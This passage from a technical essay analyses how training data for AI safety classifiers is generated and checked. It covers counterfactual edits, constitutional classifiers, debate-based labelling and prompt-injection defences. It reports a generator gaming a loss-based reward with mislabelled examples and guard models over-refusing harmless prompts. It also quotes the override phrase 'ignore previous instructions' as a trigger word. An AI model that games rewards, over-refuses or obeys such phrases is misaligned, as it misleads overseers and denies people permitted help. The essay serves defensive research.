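That conclusion applies only partly to guard models. Ordinary inference examples are easy to commission, and any of them can be used. A developer who needs requests near a new clause about tenants can't simply collect 6,600 more, and requests on unrelated topics wouldn't be a substitute.

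Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, explain why edits can fall short. Write the two labels as $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, and let $u$ be any feature that the edit leaves alone. The original and its twin have the same $u$ but opposite labels, so their contributions to the link between feature and label cancel:

$$y\,u + (-y)\,u = 0$$

In the simple linear model they analyse, the classifier therefore gives $u$ no weight. This is the desired result for "horror", but the classifier also gives no weight to meaningful features that the editor didn't change. In one of their examples, a sentence about two children eating pizza becomes false when "eating" changes to "drinking". A classifier trained on such pairs attends to verbs and may miss the equally important change from "two" to "three".

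They prove that incomplete edits can be worse than none. Suppose the meaningful features and the misleading features each carry a total signal of 1, measured as the squared length of their average values. If the edited features carry less than $(1+\sqrt{13})/6$ of the meaningful signal, or about 77%, the classifier trained with edits has a larger error than one trained without them. The exact threshold depends on the model's assumptions, but a lock dataset in which every edit changes who owns the door could teach a guard model to ignore permission, detail and stated intent, which also matter under the policy.

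Experiments with RoBERTa on language inference fit this explanation. Joshi and He trained it on 700 pairs that all used one kind of edit, then tested it on several kinds. The figures are accuracy in percent.

| Training data (1,400 examples each) | Tested on inserted words | Tested on replaced words | Tested on negation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary examples | 74.9 | 75.2 | 69.3 |
| Pairs made by inserting words | 79.3 | 67.8 | 55.0 |
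| Pairs made by replacing words | 68.6 | 79.7 | 66.0 |

Training on each set of pairs improved the classifier on that set's kind of edit and made it worse on the others. Accuracy on outside text rose when the researchers mixed more kinds of edit into a training set of fixed size.

Pairs beat ordinary examples on outside text only while the training set had fewer than about 2,000 examples. Beyond that, additional edits mostly repeated distinctions already in the set, while ordinary examples kept adding new ones. The classifier's earlier training also made a difference. With all the edits, accuracy on outside text changed from 59.7% to 60.2% for BERT but fell from 73.8% to 70.0% for RoBERTa, which was pretrained on far more text. Current guard models start from much stronger language models than either, so they may need edits less for general language skills, but they still need to be given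 an operator's rule about tenants.

The edits also strengthened an existing shortcut, which is to treat a negation as a sign of contradiction. Inserting "not" is an easy way to turn a true sentence into a contradiction, and in the edited data an even larger share of sentences with a negation were contradictions. On real examples that contain a negation but no contradiction, accuracy was 63.3% with ordinary training data and 55.7% with edits.

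One response is to allow bigger edits. *NeuroCounterfactuals* (Howard, Singer and colleagues, 2022) used a language model to rewrite film reviews, keeping them similar to the originals without requiring the smallest possible change. Training on the rewrites improved sentiment classifiers on both familiar and unfamiliar data, and in some settings worked better than training on human edits. But a freer rewrite changes several things at once, so the pair no longer isolates the reason for the new label.

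### People and language models as editors

*People Make Better Edits* (Sen, Assenmacher and colleagues, 2023), which covers sexism and hate speech, comes closest to testing a safety classifier. It uses human edits from earlier research and edits of the same posts by three language models, which are ChatGPT (GPT-3.5), Flan-T5 (a much smaller model that follows instructions) and Polyjuice (a version of GPT-2 trained to produce variations on a sentence). Polyjuice makes general changes, such as adding a negation, without a target label.

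One original post read "I do not like female engineering teachers". ChatGPT changed it to say that the writer had no preference between male and female engineering teachers. Polyjuice produced "female managers teachers", which is ungrammatical and no less sexist.

The researchers trained RoBERTa classifiers on datasets of equal size. In the hate speech datasets that included edits, half the posts were edited, and the edits went in both directions. In the corresponding sexism datasets, a quarter of the posts were edited, because the human editors had only made sexist posts harmless. Another classifier was trained on a mix of human and automatic edits, and a control was trained only on original posts. The researchers repeated the training five times and tested the classifiers on four outside datasets for hate speech and three for sexism, plus a collection of deliberately tricky cases.

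Training on human edits lowered scores on test posts from the same source as the training data but raised them on nearly all the outside tests. For hate speech, human edits gave the best average result on outside data, and ChatGPT's edits gave the second best. For sexism, the mixture did best, and its advantage over ChatGPT's edits alone was statistically significant in four of the five runs. Classifiers trained on edits from Flan-T5 or Polyjuice did poorly on outside data.

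Human edits helped more than the same amount of ordinary data here, but not in Huang and colleagues' experiment. Hate-speech classifiers may depend more on a few keywords, and pairs are good at weakening that dependence. Dataset size probably doesn't explain the difference, since the hate-speech collection had more than 12,000 original posts, far above the range in which Joshi and He found a benefit.

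To see why automatic edits did worse, two of the researchers labelled 600 of them without looking at the original posts. Overall, the edits failed to change the label in 57% of cases for sexism and 70% for hate speech. ChatGPT's edits failed in 14% and 42% of cases. The sample included 100 edits per program for each topic, so the combined failure rates for Flan-T5 and Polyjuice were about 79% and 84%.

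Edit size doesn't explain the failures. On sexist posts, people changed an average of 2.4 words and Flan-T5 changed 2.6. But Flan-T5 turned a claim that men are more willing than women to take risks into a claim that men are less willing, which still generalises about the sexes. ChatGPT changed 11.6 words on average, so its pairs were less closely matched than the human ones.

ChatGPT failed more often on hate speech, possibly because it had to write hateful posts as well as remove hate from them. It sometimes refused, and a few refusals got past the researchers' filter. One training example labelled "hate" was ChatGPT's explanation that producing hateful content would be inappropriate. A guard model trained on many examples like that could learn to flag polite refusals.

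The comparison also favoured the human edits. The earlier researchers had checked these and removed invalid ones, whereas Sen and colleagues deliberately trained on unchecked automatic edits to test whether the process could work without human labour. Their results are therefore strong evidence that automatic edits need checking, but weaker evidence that models edit badly. Newer models probably fail less often than GPT-3.5 did, and the 14% figure, based on 100 checked edits, has a margin of error of about 7 points, so a developer should measure the rate again for the model and policy in use.

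Sen and colleagues' procedure is worth copying. Their reviewers saw only the edited text, so they couldn't infer the intended label from the original. Sen and colleagues also scored how much each edit's text helped a classifier predict its assigned label. Very low scores often indicate a wrong label, so reviewers can read the lowest-scoring edits first.

Checking labels won't fix a pair in which the edit removed the wrong words. Both people and ChatGPT often made sexist posts harmless by deleting the words for women. Those edits have correct labels, but they leave "women" as strong a clue to sexism as before. Sen and colleagues warn that effective edits also tend to strengthen the link between identity terms and hate, which could make a classifier flag harmless posts about the groups it is supposed to protect.

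### Safe twins in guard-model data

Language models generate hard negatives in bulk for recent guard-model datasets. Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025) built *POLY-GUARD*, a benchmark of more than 100,000 examples from over 150 published policies. For each rule, a model with little or no safety training wrote content that broke it. The researchers then used another prompt to generate a safe version with minimal changes, which kept the sensitive topic but gave it a protective purpose such as education or defence.

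The burglary question might become "How could a burglar get into my home without anyone noticing, so that I can prevent it?" That edit probably crosses the line if the policy is based on intent, but it may not if the policy is based on detail, because a full answer would be just as useful to a burglar. The instruction to the editing model therefore has to match the policy's criterion.

In finance and law, Kang and colleagues had a model write safe and unsafe requests separately instead of editing one into the other. They then reworded only the unsafe ones to sound well-intentioned. This allows a rough comparison of the two kinds of safe example. The table gives false-positive rates calculated from the published F1 and recall, assuming equal numbers of safe and unsafe examples.

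| Guard model | Messaging platforms (safe examples edited from unsafe ones) | Finance (safe examples written separately) |
|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 39% | 1% |
| Granite Guardian (3B) | 48% | 4% |
| MDJudge 2 | 24% | under 1% |
| LlamaGuard 4 | 22% | 47% |

WildGuard, Granite Guardian and MDJudge were far worse at recognising the edited examples as safe. Developers want hard negatives to have this effect, but edits that left the examples unsafe would have it too. If 14% of the safe twins were really unsafe, a perfect guard model would seem to have a false-positive rate of 14% and an F1 of 0.93. LlamaGuard 4 shows the opposite pattern, so the subject matter plays a part too. People would have to label a sample of the flagged twins to separate these explanations.

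*SingGuard-NSFA* (2026), from a team at the Chinese company Ant Group, describes guard models for AI agents, trained using pairs of examples to detect threats such as stolen passwords and malicious code. The team gave 74 open language models definitions of 185 kinds of risk and asked each model to write a risky example and a similar harmless one together. Writing both at once keeps the second example from copying the first one's sentence structure, but it doesn't ensure that the two differ in only one respect.

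A separate model then labels each example, and the team discards any whose label differs from the intended one. A larger model repeats the check at the end. The team also removes near-duplicates within the risky examples and within the harmless ones, but keeps near-duplicates with opposite labels because they are the most informative contrasts.

The largest model's precision and recall imply a false-positive rate of about 4% on the team's own test of user requests and about 33% on requests adapted from five public benchmarks. The rate for Qwen3Guard, which didn't train on these pairs, also rises between the two tests, from about 0.5% to 40%, so the safe requests in the public set are probably just harder or less reliably labelled. The increase therefore doesn't show that the team's model learned only its own generators' idea of a harmless request. The team's experiments vary the source of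 the training data and the classifier's design but always include the hard negatives, so they don't show how much the pairs helped.

The filtering can also undo some of the benefit of pairing, because it handles risky and harmless examples independently and may discard only one example from a pair. For malicious code, the fast version of the guard model trains on 147,935 risky requests and 46,562 hard negatives. Filtering doesn't explain all of this imbalance, since some of the risky requests came from pairs written for other threats. Still, a keyword that appeared in all of these examples and nowhere else would signal a risky request 76% of the time. For prompt injection, which has 106,265 risky requests and 88,400 hard negatives, the figure would be 55%. A developer who wants pairs to make keywords less predictive of risk should count the pairs that remain complete after filtering, and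 either replace the missing examples or drop the ones left unpaired.

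## Writing borderline cases from a policy

Editing requires an existing example. A developer who has just added a clause about tenants may have none, but can give the clause to a language model and ask for some requests that the clause allows and some that it forbids. The developer chooses the label before the model writes the request, which is the reverse of the usual order. Each request keeps the label it was written for, so a wrong label means that the model didn't follow its instructions.

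### From written rules to a trained classifier

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) brought this approach to guard models at Anthropic. The method starts from a constitution, a list of plain-language rules covering both permitted and restricted content. The chemical-weapons constitution, for example, permits explaining high-school chemistry and forbids helping anyone purify restricted chemicals.

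With the lock rule, the developer would first divide the policy into forbidden categories, such as burglary and opening a stranger's safe, and permitted ones, such as trade training and opening a jammed front door. A helpful-only model, which has had no training to refuse harmful requests, would then write requests in every category, followed by harmful and harmless responses to each. Another prompted model would remove any refusals from the responses.

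Next, Sharma and colleagues put the examples into forms that hostile users use. They translate and paraphrase them, vary the instructions around them and apply known disguises. In automated red-teaming, they also describe such disguises to the helpful-only model and have it invent new ones. Labels depend on content, so a burglary question is still labeled unsafe however the model disguises it. Finally, they add harmless requests collected from contractors and fine-tune two language models, one to judge prompts and one to judge responses.

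Sharma and colleagues tuned their prototype for robustness, and it refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai. An improved version covering the same kinds of weapons had a false-positive rate of about 1.74%. They call permitted categories essential for limiting over-refusal, and they greatly expanded these categories for the improved version. But they also reset the thresholds and added more ways of rewording examples, and the new thresholds alone could account for much of the drop.

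Sharma and colleagues tested a version of the classifiers trained on the chemical-weapons constitution against ways of disguising requests that were absent from its training. The chatbot refused over 95% of these attempts with the classifiers and 14% without them. In a sample of 5,000 ordinary conversations, the classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. This average can hide errors near the policy boundary, and they report a more noticeable increase on chemistry questions.

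*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), the latest published version, kept this way of generating data but changed the classifier, which now reads each response together with its prompt. A first check that uses little compute selects which exchanges go to a second check that uses more. The system flagged 0.05% of exchanges on live traffic. Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports about 1% extra compute, compared with 23.7% for the 2025 version. These gains come mainly from the new design, so they aren't evidence that the generated borderline cases improved.

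The permitted side of the biology classifier for Claude Fable 5 was too narrow. Soon after launch, the question "What is protein?" was enough to trigger a switch to a less capable model, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*. For the August rewrite, Anthropic described benign uses in detail and asked experts inside and outside the company for comments before generating new training data. Anthropic does not report how often the retrained classifier misses harm.

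### HaloGuard's 2,940 subcategories

Astroware applied the same approach to an open guard model. The constitution in *HaloGuard 1.0* has 46 policy files, divided into 490 categories and 2,940 subcategories. Twenty-nine of the files cover harmful topics, and their 2,416 subcategories include safe content close to the harmful kind. The other 17 files cover everyday topics and contain the remaining 524 subcategories.

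Narrow subcategories make it easier to write close, safe counterparts to unsafe requests. "Violence" is too broad to have a close counterpart, but a subcategory about fire accelerants has one. The entry for that subcategory lists terms that safe and unsafe requests share, such as "pour pattern", and legitimate uses that a classifier might confuse with arson, such as analysing a fire investigator's report. It also lists three framings, three levels of detail and three formats, which give 27 combinations to cover.

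Every harmful subcategory must have a safe counterpart, and the software treats a missing one as an error. The generator writes the harmful prompt and its counterpart together, keeping the topic and vocabulary but changing the purpose. It imitates the length and tone of a prompt retrieved from a pool of real and benchmark prompts, so both prompts look like something a person might type. Astroware applies the same disguises to both, so a disguise doesn't reveal the label.

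The safe purposes come from nine fixed angles: legal, historical, scientific, statistical, journalistic, policy, clinical or forensic, detection or enforcement, and etymological. These suit a student or a police officer better than someone who is locked out. For the question about entering a neighbour's home unnoticed, the safe counterpart might be a question about burglary statistics. That is some way from the policy boundary, so a guard model could learn to separate scholarly questions from practical ones, and would then refuse the request about the jammed front door. Other parts of the dataset may fill this gap, since the listed confusions include everyday activities such as lighting a campfire.

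Automatic checks compare each label with the content, remove refusals, and reject or rewrite supposedly safe prompts that contain requests for usable harmful instructions. A judge model also rewrites prompts that no longer fit their subcategory. Rewriting preserves coverage, but it makes the label depend on how well the judge applies the policy.

The finished dataset has 1,259,451 records, an average of about 430 per subcategory. About 35% are harmful, 48% are safe but close to harmful content, and 17% are plainly harmless. More than 60% of all records are translations, so the dataset contains far fewer separate decisions about the policy than records.

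### What the benchmark scores can't establish

The smaller HaloGuard model, with 0.8 billion parameters, has an average F1 of 90.9, compared with 87.0 for the best rival, which has 7 billion. The table compares it with the best rival on each benchmark and shows which benchmarks supplied training prompts for the pool that the generator imitates.

| Benchmark | HaloGuard 0.8B | Best rival | Training prompts in the pool |
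|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Moderation | 83.7 | 81.0 | none listed |
| Aegis | 86.7 | 91.4 | yes |
| Aegis 2.0 | 87.9 | 86.8 | yes |
| ToxicChat | 83.5 | 75.6 | yes |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 100.0 | 100.0 | none listed |
| HarmBench | 98.7 | 100.0 | none listed |
| WildGuardTest | 95.9 | 88.9 | yes |

HaloGuard's two largest leads are on ToxicChat and WildGuardTest, both of which supplied training prompts. Astroware excluded the test prompts, but using the training prompts probably still made the generated data resemble those benchmarks. This doesn't explain the lead on OpenAI Moderation, and HaloGuard trails on Aegis even though Aegis also supplied training prompts.

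The high score can't be credited to the borderline cases, because the paper includes no ablation that measures their effect. Astroware could have replaced them with the same number of ordinary harmless prompts, retrained the model and compared the results. Instead, both released models trained on the same full dataset, so the high score could also come from the base model, the amount of data, the real prompts or the separately tuned thresholds.

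The larger model, with 4 billion parameters, averages about 92. The paper gives two conflicting pairs of error rates for it: a false-positive rate of 4.7% with a false-negative rate of 7.7%, and 3.5% with 9.6%. The first pair suggests that the larger model mainly misses less harm than the smaller one, while the second suggests that it mainly blocks fewer safe requests.

Astroware argues that faulty benchmark labels make its scores too low. It reviewed 1,420 errors against its own constitution and attributed 51.5% to wrong benchmark labels, including one that marked a request for a joke about men as harmful. With those labels corrected, the smaller model's F1 rises to 95.3. The paper calls this a conservative lower bound, but the review covered only cases in which HaloGuard and the benchmark disagreed. It missed any case in which both gave the same wrong label, so the corrections could only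 raise the score.

### Debating each label

HaloGuard's pipeline needs a large constitution, while the method in *BARRED* needs only a task description and, in its experiments, 10 to 30 unlabelled examples. For the lock rule, the *BARRED* method would work as follows.

1. A language model lists dimensions that affect the label, such as the asker's relationship to the property. For each dimension, it lists possible values, such as "landlord".
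2. The program randomly picks a dimension, one of its values and a target label, with each label equally likely.
3. The model writes a case that fits these choices, under an instruction to make it a challenging boundary case. It also gives a reason for the label.
4. An advocate argues for the target label and never changes its position. Two judges, one lenient and one strict, give their verdicts. If they don't both accept the label, they read the other arguments and vote again.
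5. If the judges still don't both accept the label, the generator receives their objections and rewrites the case for the same label. After a set number of failures, the program discards the case.

The same model, GPT-5-mini, plays every role. For each of four tasks, the researchers generated 1,000 examples and used them to train smaller models.

The debate can catch plain label errors. One rule forbade disclosing the GPS coordinates of individual employees, and the target label was "not disclosed", but the generator wrote a conversation in which a support agent gave the coordinates of three named technicians. Both judges rejected the label. In the revised conversation, the agent refuses to locate the technicians and gives the coordinates of two service centres instead, which makes it a good borderline case with a correct label.

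To measure the effect of checking, the researchers trained classifiers on three versions of the data and tested them on human-labelled cases. Accuracy was 0.85 with the full method, 0.58 with no checking, and 0.53 with self-refinement, in which one model criticises and rewrites its own output. Guessing would give about 0.50 if the two labels were equally common. The tests had between 112 and 200 cases, so chance could explain the gap between 0.58 and 0.53, but not the much larger gap between 0.85 and 0.58.

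The paper doesn't state which task or trained model the ablation results come from. The four tasks are handling repeated messages from a customer, protecting employees' locations, checking whether an AI agent's plan follows instructions, and recognising health advice. The ablation gives accuracies of 0.85 on human-labelled cases and 0.99 on synthetic ones, and no model in the main results has both scores. The closest is a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on health advice, with 0.85 and 0.98, but the ablation may concern another task or a model size missing from the main results. The ablation therefore supports checking on only one task, which is unidentified. Only the rule about employees' locations closely resembles a safety policy.

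The ablation doesn't isolate the effect of the debate either. The full method includes an advocate, two judges, a second vote, rewriting and discarding, while the unchecked version has none of these. Two judges voting once without an advocate might do just as well.

### What an agreement filter removes

The researchers recorded 1,350 debates for the plan-checking task. In over 30% of them, the judges didn't immediately accept the target label. Some of the disputed cases, like the conversation about the technicians, probably had wrong labels, while others may have been close calls. A filter that requires agreement can remove both kinds.

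Suppose each judge independently calls a case unsafe with probability $p$, and a filter keeps the case only if all $k$ judges agree, using their verdict as its label. The share of cases kept is

$$p^k + (1-p)^k$$

and the share of kept cases labelled unsafe is $p^k$ divided by that sum.

| Chance that a judge says "unsafe" | Kept by two judges | Labelled unsafe, if kept | Kept by five judges | Labelled unsafe, if kept |
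|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 50% | 6% | 50% |
| 0.6 | 52% | 69% | 9% | 88% |
| 0.7 | 58% | 84% | 17% | 99% |
| 0.9 | 82% | 99% | 59% | almost 100% |

Keeping only the cases on which all judges agree removes half of the most contested cases with two judges and 94% with five. The remaining labels also make contested cases look clearer than they are. But "unsafe" still becomes the more common label at $p = 0.5$, so the filter thins out the data around the boundary without moving the boundary.

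That result depends on the judges tending to give the same answers as informed people. Suppose the policy allows apprentice locksmiths' questions, but a model labels them unsafe 80% of the time. Five copies of the model, voting independently, would all vote "unsafe" on 33% of these questions and all vote "safe" on 0.03%. If only unanimous labels were kept, nearly all of them would be wrong. Adding more copies would make the agreement look more convincing without correcting the error.

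The method in *BARRED* has this risk because its generator and judges share a model. If GPT-5-mini misread the lock rule, the judges would accept an apprentice's question labelled "unsafe", but they would reject the same question labelled "safe", and the generator would rewrite it until it no longer resembled an apprentice's question. The lenient and strict instructions add some variety, but they can't give the model knowledge it lacks.

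There is some evidence that a trained classifier doesn't simply copy the judges' errors. On human-labelled health-advice cases, GPT-5-mini had an accuracy of 0.73, while a smaller model trained on its debated examples reached 0.89. Perhaps the debate removed many of the cases that GPT-5-mini gets wrong, and the clearer cases that remained were enough to teach the distinction. The researchers didn't try judges from a different model family, so the extent of the shared errors is unknown.

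Rewriting can remove a difficult question even when the program keeps the case. In one example, the generator wrote an answer describing the symptoms of several kinds of conjunctivitis, with the target label "not health advice". One judge objected in both rounds because the symptoms could influence health decisions. The revised answer names the kinds of conjunctivitis but not their symptoms. It is easier to label, but it no longer helps a classifier learn whether describing symptoms counts as advice.

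Agreement can also come from social pressure or something similar. One judge classified an explanation of vaccine ingredients as health advice, then changed its verdict, noting that both other agents disagreed. One of them was the advocate, which would have defended the target label whatever the explanation contained.

### When to discard a contested case

There is still a good reason to remove contested cases from training. If informed people split evenly over whether a landlord may open the door when a tenant doesn't answer, either label is arbitrary. Clearer cases on both sides would teach the boundary better, such as a landlord who wants to enter because a pipe has burst and one who wants to read the tenant's letters.

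This argument applies to cases that the policy leaves open, but not to cases that it settles and the judges still find difficult, such as the apprentice's question. Those difficult cases are often the hard negatives that the developer was trying to generate. Both kinds of case can produce split votes, so people need to read a sample of the discarded cases to tell them apart. If the policy settles a case, they can restore it with the right label. If not, they can propose a clearer rule or add the case to the human-labelled boundary set with everyone's votes.

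Ilin and colleagues faced a similar choice when selecting examples to train their generator. They trained a small classifier and, using a rule of thumb, discarded the 20% of examples with the highest loss as likely errors or outliers. Of the rest, they kept those with above-average loss. If only 5% of the original labels were wrong, at least three-quarters of the discarded examples had correct labels, and some were probably the borderline cases most useful for training the classifier.

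### Rewarding a generator for the classifier's mistakes

The Apple team also tried the opposite of an agreement filter, using reinforcement learning to seek out cases that the classifier gets wrong. The generator soon began producing mislabelled examples because its reward was the classifier's loss, which is also high when the classifier is right and the label is wrong.

For an example labelled "safe", the loss is $-\ln(1-f(x))$, where $f(x)$ is the classifier's unsafe score. Suppose the generator writes a truly safe borderline request, and the classifier wrongly scores it 0.6. The reward is 0.92. If the generator instead writes something blatantly unsafe that is still labelled "safe", and the classifier correctly scores it 0.99, the reward is 4.6, five times the reward for the borderline case the developer wanted.

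After this training, the generator's "safe" prompts varied in quality. One asked for help with a history project on mass shootings in the United States, which could be a useful hard negative. Another asked for a way to manipulate people's beliefs. A third read only "Can you show me how to do it myself?", which can't be labeled without knowing what "it" refers to.

Ilin and colleagues measured the effect on ToxicChat with F1 and AUPR, the area under the precision-recall curve. Like AUROC, AUPR depends on how well the scores rank unsafe requests above safe ones and doesn't require a threshold.

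| Training data | F1 | AUPR |
|---|---|---|
| Cleaned public datasets | 0.69 | 0.74 |
| With examples from an ordinarily fine-tuned generator | 0.57 | 0.78 |
| With examples after one round of the reward | 0.57 | 0.78 |
| With examples after two rounds of the reward | 0.47 | 0.69 |

On one benchmark, the fine-tuned generator's examples lowered F1 but improved the ranking, which suggests that they shifted the scores and that a new threshold might have recovered some of the loss. F1 rose on the other three benchmarks. But after two rounds of the reward, the ranking was worse than with the public datasets alone, and a new threshold can't fix that.

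A safer reward would pay only for examples whose labels pass a separate check:

$$r = c(x, y)\,\ell\big(f(x), y\big)$$

Here $c(x,y)$ is 1 if the check confirms the label and 0 otherwise. The generator would no longer get a reward for the blatantly unsafe text labelled "safe", as long as the check caught the wrong label. But if the check were another language model, the generator could learn to exploit that model's mistakes too. Sharma and colleagues' red-teaming avoids this incentive because the label comes from the forbidden request and the generator gets no reward for the classifier's loss.

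Some labels can be checked without a model's judgement. *HaloGuard 1.0* describes a continuing contest with a repeating cycle. People attack a guarded AI agent for four days, then Astroware spends three days retraining the guard on the successful attacks. To test whether the agent leaks secrets, Astroware plants known values, such as a password, in its environment and looks for exact matches in its output, so a convincing fake doesn't count as a leak. The paper doesn't yet report how much each cycle improves the guard. Exact matching can't label the landlord's request, which has no planted answer, so someone has to apply the policy.

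## Finding traces of the generator

Generated examples carry traces of the process that made them, even when someone has checked every label against the policy. Text from language models tends to have characteristic openings, lengths and levels of politeness, and translation and filtering leave traces too. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey of how models pick up misleading cues, distinguishes correlations that exist in the world from those that arise only from how the sample was collected. For instance, real requests that mention ransomware are probably unsafe more often than requests that mention bread. But if "I need to" predicts "unsafe" only in a developer's dataset, that correlation is an artifact.

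### When style predicts the label

A recognisable synthetic style moves the boundary mainly when it is more common in one class than in the other. Let $\pi$ be the unsafe share of a dataset, $g_u$ the generated share of its unsafe examples and $g_s$ the generated share of its safe ones. The chance that a generated example is unsafe is

$$P(\text{unsafe} \mid \text{generated}) = \frac{\pi g_u}{\pi g_u + (1-\pi) g_s}$$

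If half the dataset is unsafe, this gives:

| Generated share of unsafe examples | Generated share of safe examples | Chance that a generated example is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 100% |
| 90% | 10% | 90% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 100% | 100% | 50% |

In the bottom two rows, recognising generated text doesn't help a classifier predict the label. The top row describes *Fence*, in which researchers at JPMorgan Chase trained a guard for a financial search engine on 500 harmless queries from its logs and 500 generated unsafe ones. A classifier could have fitted that data perfectly by detecting generated text, without learning anything about the policy.

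Having the same share of synthetic examples in each class isn't always enough, because two fully synthetic classes can still differ in style. Ilin and colleagues took this risk by using censored models for one class and uncensored models for the other.

A style that both classes share causes a different problem. Suppose every lock request in the dataset, safe or unsafe, is a polite, complete sentence. The guard model can't use politeness to tell the classes apart, but it also hasn't been trained on anything like "lock jammed help", and it could mislabel such text as either safe or unsafe. Balancing the labels won't fix this, because the dataset will still lack text that resembles real use.

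According to the survey, a model may rely on a misleading cue instead of the features that should decide the label because the cue is easier to learn or less noisy. Both conditions are likely near the policy boundary. If 15% of the borderline labels are wrong, a classifier that applied the policy perfectly would match only 85% of them. A stock phrase that predicted the label 95% of the time would fit the data better.

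### Failures in HaloGuard's data

The early HaloGuard model learned to flag ordinary Chinese sentences because it was trained on translations of harmful prompts but not of their harmless counterparts. Astroware then translated the harmless prompts too, covering 46 languages. *HaloGuard 1.0* describes the resulting improvement as partial. The figures below are for the smaller model.

| Language group | Safe prompts wrongly flagged | Harmful share of training examples |
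|---|---|---|
| English | 22.1% | 45.4% |
| Chinese, Japanese, Korean | 22.5% | 25.4% |
| Arabic script | 22.9% | 27.7% |
| European languages and Hebrew | 16.2% | 26.7% |
| Indic | 68.5% | 28.7% |
| Southeast Asian | 62.7% | 30.1% |

Astroware compares the other groups with an English false-positive rate of 4.3%, but that figure comes from different benchmarks. On this test the English rate is 22.1%, and the guard model does about as well in Chinese, Japanese, Korean and the Arabic-script languages. The model therefore no longer seems to flag text just because it is in a non-Latin script.

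The two very high rates may each come from one language. The published average of 23.9% matches the table if each group is weighted by its number of languages in PolyGuardPrompts, a 17-language test set. Hindi is the only Indic language in that set, and Thai is the only Southeast Asian one.

Astroware attributes these rates to a shortage of harmful training examples in the two groups. That explanation doesn't fit the table, because three groups with even smaller harmful shares do much better. A shortage of harmful examples would also normally make a classifier flag fewer inputs. The cause remains unclear, and a developer who only counted labels by language would have had no warning.

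In another failure, a model that Astroware had asked for a translation refused in Swahili, and the pipeline stored the refusal as a harmless prompt because its filter looked for English phrases. Astroware now converts each translation into a vector and compares it with those of 16 typical refusals in several languages. On a similarity scale with a maximum of 1, real refusals scored between 0.85 and 0.95 and genuine translations between 0.40 and 0.61, so a cut-off of 0.72 separates them.

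Removing refusals leaves a subtler trace. Translators typically refused between 5% and 20% of the harmful prompts in each language. If they refused the most explicit ones, the translated harmful prompts are milder overall than the English ones. Astroware also checks that harmful translations keep their original intent, but it doesn't check harmless ones because a softened harmless request is still harmless. As a result, vague or softened phrasing can remain only in the harmless examples.

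Even that check doesn't work in every language. In a trial with Amharic, the checking model rejected 29 of 30 harmful translations that manual review found accurate, so Astroware switched it off for Amharic, Hausa and Yoruba.

Generated prompts also tended to be about one length band longer than requested. Astroware compensates by asking for shorter text and protecting very short prompts. Its generator writes each harmful prompt together with its safe counterpart, so both probably run long. This makes the data less realistic, but it doesn't make length a clue to which prompt is harmful. If a developer took unsafe prompts from real users and generated only the safe ones, the extra length would teach the guard model to treat long prompts as safe.

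### Trigger words in prompt-injection defences

The most detailed measurements of surface cues come from defences against prompt injection, in which an attacker uses text to try to override an operator's instructions. These defences have a narrower task than most guard models, and much of their training data comes from collected attacks. The attacks repeat a few phrases, such as "ignore previous instructions", so a classifier can score well in training by reacting to the word "ignore".

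In *InjecGuard*, Li and Liu (2024) looked for such trigger words by comparing each word's frequency rank in attacks with its rank in harmless prompts. A language model and three people with security expertise reduced the list to 113 words. GPT-4o-mini then wrote 339 harmless sentences, each containing one, two or three of them. ProtectAIv2, a guard model for prompt injection, accepted 86% of ordinary harmless prompts, 76% of the sentences with one trigger word and 46% of those with three. Three other guards accepted fewer than 6% of the trigger-word sentences, but they also rejected most ordinary harmless prompts, so their scores are weaker evidence about trigger words.

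A small batch of generated attacks made this problem worse. To cover rare formats such as spreadsheets and log files, Li and Liu generated 435 attacks, less than 3% of the attacks in their training data, without matching harmless examples. Their own guard model's detection of attacks rose from 70% to 76%, but its accuracy on the harmless trigger-word sentences fell from 75% to 64%.

In *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested five guards on the 113 harmless sentences with three trigger words, then on the same sentences with those words removed. The figures are percentages of harmless prompts flagged.

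| Guard | Ordinary prompts | Three trigger words | Trigger words removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAIv2 | 13.8 | 53.9 | 23.8 |
| LakeraGuard | 9.1 | 58.5 | 47.7 |
| PromptGuard2 | 7.4 | 11.5 | 1.7 |
| FMOPS | 65.3 | 86.7 | 78.7 |
| Deepset | 65.9 | 87.6 | 86.7 |

The ordinary prompts differ from the trigger-word sentences in many ways, so the removal test better measures the effect of the trigger words. They account for 30 of the 40 percentage points by which ProtectAIv2's false-alarm rate rises, but only 11 of LakeraGuard's 49. Most of LakeraGuard's false alarms must have another cause, perhaps the topics or GPT-4o-mini's style. LakeraGuard flagged only about 20% of the three-word sentences in Li and Liu's test, so the product or its settings may have changed since 2024.

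Li and colleagues describe increases of up to 50 points from a single trigger word. These sentences contain three trigger words, but only two guards showed increases close to 50 points. The researchers also tested chat models that developers had fine-tuned to resist injection. On the trigger-word sentences, these models' refusal rates ranged from 3 points lower to 12 points higher than those of the undefended originals.

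The fine-tuned models reacted far more to position than the undefended ones. When a prompt contained two unrelated exam questions, a version of Llama 3 trained with a defence called StruQ refused the first question 6% of the time and the second 90% of the time. The undefended model refused them 0.5% and 4% of the time. Some caution about a second task may be intended, because injected instructions often follow legitimate text. Still, a guard model could learn the same cue from a dataset in which harmful requests always come last.

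Li and Zhao (2026), in *The Autonomy Tax*, found a cue made of two parts, a trigger word and security vocabulary. They tested defended chat models on 61 harmless technical prompts that contained trigger words, 31 of which also used security vocabulary. A version of Llama 3 trained with the StruQ defence refused about 70% of the prompts, with or without security vocabulary. A version trained with another defence, SecAlign, refused 14 of the 31 prompts with security vocabulary but only 1 of the 30 without it. For example, the SecAlign version would help override a timeout setting but not bypass a certificate check in a development environment. Li and Zhao chose prompts on which defended models had failed, so these rates don't describe ordinary traffic.

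### Counting phrases by label

The easiest test for artifacts is a table showing how often each cue occurs with each label. Cues include words, opening phrases, length, punctuation, language, the generator and its prompt.

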